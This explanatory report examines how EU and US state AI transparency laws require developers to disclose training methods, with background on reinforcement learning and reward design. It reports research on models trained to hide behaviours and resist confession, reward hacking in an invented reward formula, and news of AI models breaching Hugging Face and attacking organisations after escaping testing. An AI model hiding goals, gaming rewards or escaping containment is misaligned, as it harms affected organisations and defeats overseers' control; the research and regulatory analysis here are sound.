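# Legal transparency obligations covering AI training methods

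## Training methods and the people who might be told about them

AI transparency laws require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose facts about those models to the public or to an authority. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois each passed such a law between September 2025 and July 2026. National rules in the United States and China also touch on such disclosure. A developer could disclose its training method, which is the procedure that turns data and computing power into a working model, including its stages, objectives, algorithms and sources of reward or feedback.

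A law requiring developers to disclose how they made a model might demand one sentence or several hundred pages, and the disclosure might go only to a government office that keeps it confidential. Whether such a law makes a developer reveal a new training method therefore depends on what counts as new, how much detail the law requires and who can read the disclosure.

### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. A schoolchild could work out that a 95-minute film starting at 7:50 ends at 9:25. A model that reliably gives that answer has usually gone through several kinds of training.

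Pretraining comes first and is the largest stage. The developer feeds the model a vast body of text, and at every point the model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Somewhere in that text there may be a sentence like "it starts at 7:50 and runs 95 minutes, so we'll be out by 9:25". If the model gave the token after "by" a probability of only 2 per cent, training nudges the weights so that the probability rises. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the standard objective as a sum of logarithms, which training tries to make as large as possible:

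J(θ) = Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, P is the probability the model gives that token based on all the earlier ones, and θ is the model's weights. A probability of 2 per cent adds about −3.9 to the sum and a probability of 50 per cent adds about −0.7, so better predictions raise the total. The formula doesn't measure truth or helpfulness. A model that has only been pretrained may well respond to the film question with three more questions like it, because exam papers often list similar questions in a row.

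Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the model's behaviour and skills. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes as practice on curated pairs of prompts and responses. The model learns from these pairs to answer prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model generates its own responses and training adjusts it towards those that score higher.

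Much then depends on where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers (a bare "9:25", say, and one that shows the working) and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and then scores the language model's attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a short program checks whether the answer matches 9:25. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, describes this as the difference between a learned judge and a program. Neither suits every task. A review of the film has no correct answer, so developers can use rubrics instead. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how another language model marks the response against several explicit criteria, and the marks combine into one number.

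Suppose the model tries the film question eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.375. GRPO, an algorithm common in this kind of training, subtracts that average from each reward, so right answers count as +0.625 and wrong ones as −0.375. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every figure is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

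### What makes a training method new

A developer can get a better model without changing its training methods, by using more text or by training a bigger model for longer. Both take more computation, which the laws measure in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The three state laws use a figure of 10^26 FLOP, and the top tier of the EU's AI Act starts at 10^25. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and a hundred thousand such chips would need just under twelve days. A FLOP total measures only the quantity of computation, so two developers can each use 10^26 operations with quite different methods.

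A method is new when the developer changes the objective, the source of reward or the sequence of stages. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds a term to the objective that pushes a model to make its written reasoning more informative to a monitor, and a penalty that discourages it from giving its words private meanings. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) changes the source of feedback. Its alignment signal comes entirely from probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and the researchers keep refitting them as the model changes. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines a stage added before post-training that is meant to instil particular motivations. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) changes both the stages and the source of reward. It adds a stage of reinforcement learning on raw internet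 text, with a reward based on comparing the model's guess at a missing passage with the actual passage.

Some cases are hard to classify. Verma describes GSPO, a variant of GRPO that makes one statistical correction for a whole response instead of one for each token. That change stopped a catastrophic collapse in the training of one family of models, but engineers could reasonably disagree about whether it is a new method or a repair to an old one. Whether a change is one of method or quantity also doesn't determine how important it is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models might stop reasoning in legible language if developers greatly scale up a kind of reinforcement learning they already use.

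### Three levels of disclosure

Suppose a company had invented reinforcement learning on pretraining data and kept it private. It could disclose only the method's existence, by announcing that its latest model went through a new stage of training. Outsiders would then know that some older findings may not apply to the new model, but they would have no way to tell which ones.

A general description would add that the stage applies reinforcement learning to internet text and rewards the model for predicting a passage correctly. With that information, another expert could reason about the likely effects and perhaps build something similar. A recipe would let that expert reproduce the stage, so it would have to explain how to cut the text into passages, how to decide whether a prediction matches, which data to use, how many attempts to allow, which algorithm settings to use, and where the stage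 falls among the others.

A description of a training method is further from a recipe than it looks. GRPO is public, yet Verma notes that a team that later improved on it reported that a naive version scored far lower and collapsed. In one of Verma's own runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. His handbook has more than 600 pages, all about training on one or a few processors, and he wrote it partly because each research paper explains one piece and leaves out the order in which to use the pieces. Published work often falls somewhere between a description and a recipe, giving a complete algorithm but no account of the data.

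### Five audiences

The public is the widest audience. It includes the developer's competitors, so a method that a company publishes stops being secret.

Regulators, the government bodies that administer a law, may receive material that nobody else outside the company sees. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services directs developers to an online portal for confidential reports, which it describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

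Downstream providers build another company's model into their own AI systems, as when a firm sells a legal research tool built on someone else's chatbot. They need to know what the model can do and where it fails, which is different from knowing how to train it. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission names them and the authorities as recipients of information that developers of general-purpose AI models must document.

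Auditors and evaluators who examine a model or a company under contract with the developer may see a great deal but be free to repeat very little of it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises.

Independent alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them, and they neither work for the model's developer nor hold a contract with it. Unless a law gives them special access, they are members of the public, though unusually good at using what they read. The same person can move between audiences. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. A professor on that panel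 is acting for the regulator, which does not settle whether she could use anything she learned there in her own research.

The level of detail disclosed can vary independently of the audience. A law could require that a regulator receive the full recipe for a new training method while the public learns only that the method exists, and a newspaper might fairly call both disclosure.

### Why an alignment researcher might need the method

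A safety technique that works on models trained one way may fail on models trained another way. The most direct evidence comes from *AuditBench*, in which Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess when asked. They then had an automated investigator search for the behaviours using different sets of tools. Its success varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made the audits harder still. An audit that finds nothing is therefore difficult to interpret when nobody outside the company knows how the model was trained. The study does not show that the failed audits would have succeeded if the investigator had known the training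 method. The most effective tools used auxiliary models to write varied prompts, which seems to require access to the model more than knowledge of its training.

A general description may also not be enough. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried seven forms of consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, on 108 models with deliberately implanted misbehaviour. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, and increased sycophancy, in which it tells users what they want to hear. Africa and Mani suspect that the labelling step matters more here than the rule for choosing among outputs. A developer could disclose that it used consistency training without mentioning the labelling. Later training stages can matter as much. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*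 found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what midtraining had instilled. Most of those experiments used a single simple setting and one run per condition, so the strength of the effect in a commercial model is still uncertain.

### The laws and their dates

The AI Act took effect in stages. The EU's legislators signed it on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online, and it entered into force that August, but its chapter on general-purpose AI models applied only from 2 August 2025. Developers then had a year to comply before the AI Office could use its enforcement powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For models already on the market before August 2025, the deadline is generally 2 August 2027. The amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 did not change the date when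 enforcement starts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

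In the United States, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act has two signature dates because Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original on condition that the legislature amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose heavier duties start a year after the law takes effect (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

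| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose AI models) | 13 June 2024 | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025: 2 August 2027 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (reports); Attorney General (penalties) |
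| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services (reports); Attorney General (penalties) |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; published frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (reports); Attorney General (reports and penalties) |

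## What the European technical file must say about training

Article 53(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires almost every provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation covering the model's training and testing process and the results of its evaluations. A provider is a company or other body that puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. The provider must keep this file up to date, but need only share it when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

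### The wording of Annex XI

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the file. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the full text on its *Annex XI* page. For a new training method, the important passage is point 2(b) of Section 1. It requires the provider to describe the design of the model and of the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques". The provider must also explain its key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them, what it designed the model to optimise for, and the relevance of the different parameters.

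On any ordinary reading, a new form of reinforcement learning is a training technique, and its reward is part of what the model optimises for. The word "parameters" is harder to interpret. Engineers normally use it for a model's weights, but nobody could explain the relevance of several hundred billion weights one by one. The drafters may have meant the settings engineers choose for a training run, in which case the provider would have to discuss at least the important ones.

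Providers can dispute how much they have to write. The annex requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small model can have a shorter file than a leading chatbot. It also requires a "detailed description" of the model's elements but only "relevant information" about its development. A provider could argue that training is part of development and therefore doesn't require a detailed description.

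Section 2 of the annex adds requirements for models with systemic risk, the Act's top tier. Where applicable, their providers must describe in detail their measures for adversarial testing and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends, and most new post-training methods would count as either alignment or fine-tuning. The annex's wording is clumsy, though, and a provider might read "measures" as the procedures around fine-tuning and leave out the method itself.

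The Code of Practice implements Section 2 with a narrower list. Under Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The list has no separate entry for fine-tuning. A company that trains its model to refuse to help with weapons would presumably describe that training as a safety mitigation. If the same company invented a reinforcement-learning method to improve the model's programming, it could reasonably omit the method from this list and cover it only in the more general file that Section 1 requires.

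### The Model Documentation Form

The Code's Transparency chapter includes a template, the Model Documentation Form, for that general file. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the full form, and the Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is a version providers can fill in. Signatories must document at least everything in the form by the time they put a model on the EU market, though they can use a different layout. A company that hasn't signed this chapter, such as xAI, must, according to the Commission, show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies with the Act.

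Three tick-boxes beside each field show who the information is for: the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. These are the fields closest to training:

| Field | Recommended length or precision | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications of the model | 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
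| Design specifications of the training process | 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data curation methodologies | 300 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | Yes | Yes | No |
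| Training time | Days for the AI Office, a broad range for national authorities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures for the AI Office, order of magnitude for national authorities | Yes | Yes | No |

A new training method belongs mainly in the 400-word field, where the provider gives "a general description of the main steps or stages involved in the training process", along with its techniques, key design choices and assumptions. The word "general" doesn't appear in the annex's point on training, and its addition in the form lowers the level of detail a provider is likely to aim for. The provider also decides what counts as a main step or a key choice. A statistical correction like GSPO could therefore be covered only by a phrase such as "we used reinforcement learning", although an entire new stage of reinforcement learning would be hard to leave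 out.

The decision-rationale field is where the provider explains how and why it made those choices. It could be useful to someone studying alignment, because a company might explain there that it changed a reward after seeing its model cheat. In the 100-word field on the model's design, the provider need only give "basic insight" into how it designed the model.

Parts of a training method can also appear in the file's data fields. The field on obtaining and selecting data includes how people annotated the data and which models and methods produced synthetic data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's comparisons between answers are annotated data, so a provider that fills in this field properly would have to describe how it collected them. The curation field covers steps such as removing advertisements from web pages or splitting text into tokens. Of the longer descriptions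 in the table, downstream providers receive only this one.

The recommended lengths give some idea of the drafters' priorities. Those for the model's design, the training process and the rationale for it total 700 words. Those for the longer data fields total 1,400, including two fields that are not in the table, on biases and on unsuitable sources such as illegal content. The field on unsuitable sources has a recommended length of 400 words, the same as for the whole training process. Providers can write more than the recommended lengths.

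The computation field is more precise but less informative about method. The AI Office would see 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while a national authority would see 10^25. Both figures are totals for all of training, so they don't show how much computation went into pretraining and how much into reinforcement learning unless the provider volunteers the split when it explains its measurements.

### The form's own example

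The form includes a sample entry of fewer than 80 words for the training process. In it, an imaginary provider starts with random weights and trains the model in two steps using Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm. The model first goes through a large body of text once, learning to predict the next word. It then goes through a dataset of human preferences ten times, to align it with human values and make it more useful.

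An expert would learn little from this that she couldn't have guessed. She'd know the order of the stages and the number of passes over the data, but not the size of the text collection, who expressed the preferences or what instructions those people received. She couldn't tell whether the provider used reinforcement learning, because a developer can use a preference dataset either to train a reward model or to adjust the language model directly.

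The sample answer describes a conventional method, so a provider with something unusual to report might need to write more. But it is the only one on the form, and a company that wants to keep its methods private has good reason to copy its level of detail.

### A new method on the form

Suppose a company invents a training stage in which the model must predict the results of its own actions. Its entry for the 400-word field might read:

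> We train the model in three stages. It first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, using the cross-entropy loss. We then fine-tune it on example conversations. Finally, we use reinforcement learning to train it to carry out long software tasks. Before each action, the model writes a prediction of the action's effects. Its reward combines task success, measured by automated tests, with the accuracy of these predictions. We designed this stage to produce a model that finishes long tasks with few unwanted side effects.

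The company might add, under decision rationale, that its earlier models kept repeating commands that had just failed, and that predicting the results stopped this.

This entry is more specific than the form's sample and would probably be acceptable. The AI Office could still ask for more, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and signatories commit to providing additional information that the Office needs for its work.

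The entry would also be useful to an alignment researcher, if she could read it. She might notice that a model could raise its score by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. Whether that would happen in practice depends on a number that the entry leaves out. Say the company calculates the reward as

R = S + λA

where S is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, A is the share of predictions that come true, and λ is the weight that the company gives to prediction. An honest attempt at a difficult bug succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and half of its predictions come true, so it earns 0.4 + 0.5λ on average. A model that just lists the files in a folder over and over fixes nothing, but it predicts every result correctly and earns λ.

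Training favours the honest attempt when λ is below 0.8 and the useless behaviour of listing files when λ is above 0.8. At 0.5, the honest attempt earns 0.65 and listing files earns 0.5. At 1, they earn 0.9 and 1 respectively. The company could submit the same entry, word for word, in either case.

Somebody trying to reproduce the method would be missing a good deal more than λ:

- The rest of the reward design. What decides whether a prediction came true: an exact match, or another model's judgement? And what stops the model from making predictions so vague that they can't fail?
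- The data mix. Other fields on the form cover the general character of the data and its total size, but the provider need not list the tasks or give their proportions and difficulty.
- The hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers fix before a run, such as how far each step may move the weights and how many times the model attempts each task. The annex's reference to "parameters" might cover the most important of these, but the sample entry contains almost none.
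- The failed attempts. The company may have spent months on versions that collapsed or learned to list files. The form has a field for why the company made its choices and none for what it tried and abandoned.

Annex XI requires far less disclosure than a full training recipe like the one published for Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the team released the training source code, the datasets, and model weights saved at intermediate points in training. Schlag (2026) describes the accompanying technical report as a 119-page guide to training a language model from scratch.

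### What downstream providers receive

Article 53(1)(b) requires a model's provider to make information available to downstream providers, such as the firm with the legal research tool, without waiting for an authority to request it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, many of which match Annex XI: the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, its input and output formats, and the type, source and curation of its data. But Annex XII has no equivalent of Annex XI's point 2(b), so the provider of the invented method could tell the firm how it cleaned its training text without mentioning that the model learned to predict its own actions.

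The firm can request more information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, signatories to the Code must supply additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. If the model tended to list files, the firm might have a reasonable claim to know about it. Its claim to know the reward formula would be much weaker, because the Code protects trade secrets here and the firm could comply without the formula.

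### The public summary covers data

Article 53(1)(d) is the only part of Article 53 that requires a provider to publish anything about training. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used, at the latest when it puts the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary's main purpose is to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their rights over the data. The Commission also hopes it will help researchers study a model's limitations and the risks from its data.

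The summary covers data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. For text, the provider picks one of three size ranges: under a billion tokens, a billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The provider also names the large public datasets it used and lists the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content. It does not have to give the exact mix of sources. The Commission states that it deliberately left "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models" confidential.

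The template mentions reinforcement learning only as a source of data. One section covers training directly on another model's outputs, with AI feedback as an example, and another covers human-generated data from reinforcement learning. In the invented case, the company might have to say that it paid programmers to write software tasks. The model itself makes the predictions during training, so they probably wouldn't count as another model's outputs. The public could therefore read the whole summary without learning that the method exists.

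Published summaries follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text. From this, a reader learns that Anthropic used reinforcement learning and some kind of human or AI preferences, which few readers would have doubted. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data also apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If a later release used a new training method on the same kinds of data, the summary would not show the change.

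Many summaries give little detail even about data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 line or Mistral's 3-series models. Providers have since published more. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the figures for August 2026, and *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the same lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that it has now found 80 summaries. By the lab's preliminary count, another 46 models should have a summary but don't.

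The lab grades the summaries using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's summary gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Apertus's gets A and A+. The grades measure how well a provider describes its data, so a summary could get top grades without mentioning rewards or algorithms.

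### Open models and old versions

Article 53(2) exempts some providers of open models from keeping the technical file for authorities and from their duties towards downstream providers. The exemption applies if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture information and usage information are public. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and every open model still needs a public summary.

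A company doesn't have to publish its training method to qualify for the exemption. An open model's weights are public, but they contain no record of the rewards used in training. In Schlag's comparison of openness, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta's Llama get full marks for releasing weights but only an intermediate mark for training code. A small company could therefore invent a training method, release the resulting model openly and have no duty under Article 53 to describe the method to anyone.

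Companies that modify an existing model also have a lighter duty. Most don't become providers. Those whose changes are large enough to make them providers need to document only the modification and its new training data, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If the modification is a new training method, the file could be short but unusually relevant.

For models that need a file, the Code requires signatories to update it when relevant facts change, including for updated versions of the same model, and to keep earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. The form has no field requiring providers to declare that a method is new, so those earlier versions may be the best evidence of a change. If last year's entry describes two stages of training and this year's describes three, an official who obtained both could see that the company had added a stage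 and ask what it does.

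## What the EU's AI Office receives and what it may pass on

An official who wants to compare last year's technical file with this year's must first ask the provider for both. If the provider of one of the most capable models has signed the relevant part of the Code of Practice, the AI Office can also expect a safety report without asking. That report must cover the training method.

### Asking for the technical file

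According to the European Commission, the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of any request under the Model Documentation Form, and it can request only those items on the form that are strictly necessary for its tasks at that moment. An official investigating a copyright complaint could ask for the data fields but would have trouble justifying a request for the 400 words on the training process. National authorities can't use the form to request information from the provider directly. They go through the AI Office, mainly when they are checking a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model.

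A provider could therefore write a careful account of a new training method and keep it for ten years without any official reading it.

### The Model Report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to giving the AI Office two documents without waiting for a request. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, explains how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The company gives the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of approving it. The Framework covers procedures, so it need not describe how the company trained any particular model.

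The Model Report covers a particular model, and its first measure, Measure 7.1, is the closest the EU's rules come to requiring signatories to say what is new about a training method. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories must provide "a high-level description" of several features of the model, among them "how the model has been developed, including its training method and data". They must also describe "how these differ from other models they have made available on the market".

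A signatory that described only its data and left out the method would not comply, because the chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that the text requires. In ordinary English, the word often introduces only a few examples.

The comparison with earlier models is probably the most useful part, because the company has to state the differences itself. It compares the model only with its own models already on the market, so it doesn't have to decide whether its method is new to science. A method counts as a difference when it first reaches customers in one of the company's models, even if a rival published it two years earlier or the company had already used it for a year in internal models.

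The weak point is "high-level". The invented company from the discussion of the technical file, which rewards its model for predicting the results of its own actions, could write:

> We trained this model in three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on long software tasks. Unlike our earlier models, it predicts the effects of each action during reinforcement learning, and the accuracy of these predictions forms part of its reward.

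That is a general description of the method, and it would tell the AI Office most of what the 400-word field would. But the company might prefer this:

> Compared with our earlier models, we used more reinforcement learning and a wider range of software tasks.

The vaguer version could also be true, and it is certainly high-level. The measure sets no minimum length. Under the chapter, though, signatories should interpret every measure in light of its aim, which is to assess and limit systemic risks, and match the level of detail to the risk. An official could use either principle to demand more detail if the new reward plausibly affected how safely the model acts. But she would first have to suspect that something was missing, and she could not learn that from the vaguer version.

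### Other parts of the report that could reveal a method

Signatories must also describe all of the model's safety mitigations and their limitations, and the chapter doesn't limit this description to a high level. One limitation it gives as an example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to spot. A new method of training a model to refuse dangerous requests would therefore need a fuller description than a new method of making it better at programming.

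Another measure requires the company to give a high-level description of the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. The AI Office could in principle learn of a method before the company has applied it. The chapter treats this information as subject to change, so a company that drops the plan hasn't broken a promise. The required description covers only techniques for further developing the current model. For "more advanced models", the company has to describe only how their capabilities and propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as deceiving users) may differ. A company could plausibly leave out a method that it was saving for an entirely new model.

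Measure 7.5 asks for information about material changes in the "systemic risk landscape", meaning changes that affect how companies should assess and limit these risks. It gives four examples:

- scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving models, a scaling law being a regular relationship between, say, the amount of computation and performance;
- new architectures that make models much more efficient or capable;
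- anything relevant to whether safeguards work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read;
- training techniques that make distributed training, which spreads the work across many machines, considerably more efficient or feasible.

Only the last of these is explicitly about training techniques, and it is narrow. The example about written reasoning may matter more in practice. If the invented company's model had started writing its predictions in a private shorthand, the report should include this. The AI Office would then know of an effect of the method and could ask about its cause.

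### When the Office gets the report

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they put the model on the EU market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the signatory's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the information on the risk landscape, but it need not describe the training method.

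A company that launched a model on Monday 1 March 2027 could therefore wait until Monday 22 March to tell the AI Office how it had trained the model, which by then might have millions of users.

The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The chapter's examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. If the update is needed because the company deliberately changed the model, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed in relevant ways, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model the company has already assessed.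 Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed in the report and why.

Companies must report serious incidents separately. A company whose model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The root-cause analysis can come later and must cover the factors that contributed to the model's harmful outputs. If the cause was training that rewarded the model for getting around obstacles, the company would probably have to say so in an honest analysis.

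| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it must contain about training |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | After a request | Main stages, techniques and key design choices |
| Safety and Security Framework | Within five business days of the company approving it | Nothing about a particular model's method |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later | High-level description of the method and how it differs from those of earlier models |
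| Serious incident reports | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Root-cause analysis, which might concern training |

### The published version

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or limit systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards. The measure doesn't list the training method among the required contents, and it allows signatories to remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the chapter's test for being similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

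The public version of the invented company's report could therefore leave out the predictions completely. But the company might count them as a safety measure, on the grounds that a model that foresees side effects will cause fewer of them. It would then have to describe them at least in general terms, unless it could show that they were commercially sensitive.

### Companies that haven't signed

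Companies commit to sending Model Reports by signing a voluntary code. In September 2026, the European Commission's list showed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has committed to sending Model Reports but has not adopted the Model Documentation Form. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act and explain to the AI Office how their measures achieve this. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that the Office may expect standards comparable to the Code's, but notes that holding these companies to the Code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. A non-signatory could therefore argue that it needn't explain how a new model's training differs from the last one's unless the AI Office asks.

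### What the Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, request a provider's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies (European Commission, *Article 91*). The request must specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

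The AI Office can request further information only if it needs that information to assess compliance. Suppose an official reads the invented company's report and wants to know λ, the weight that the company gives to accurate predictions. The number is in neither the report nor the technical file, so she must show that she needs it for that purpose. Scientific interest wouldn't be enough. If the model had broken out of a test environment, she could argue that she can't judge the company's risk assessment without knowing what the training rewarded. That argument would be much harder to make if the model had only wasted customers' money by listing files.

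Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can do so when the answers to its requests are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API, an interface for sending a model inputs and receiving its outputs, or through other technical means "including source code".

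An expert with API access could find out how the model behaves, but not why. She might notice that it tends to list files, but to find λ she would need the training code, and the article doesn't make clear whether she could get it. The AI Office could argue that training code is source code on any normal reading. The provider could reply that the article grants access to the model, and that training code isn't part of the model. Such a dispute could end up in court.

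The Commission may also request that a provider take measures to comply with Article 53, according to the current text of Article 93 in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, it could presumably require a better technical file from a provider that had described a complicated new method only as "reinforcement learning". In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

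Latham & Watkins explain that fines under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company that signs the Code can still be fined, but the AI Office will take its commitments into account when setting the amount.

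### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after two incidents that put it under pressure to use them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

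The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen didn't mention training methods. She said some providers of advanced models had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

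If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it for failing to answer only after sending another one.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the two incidents. It had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

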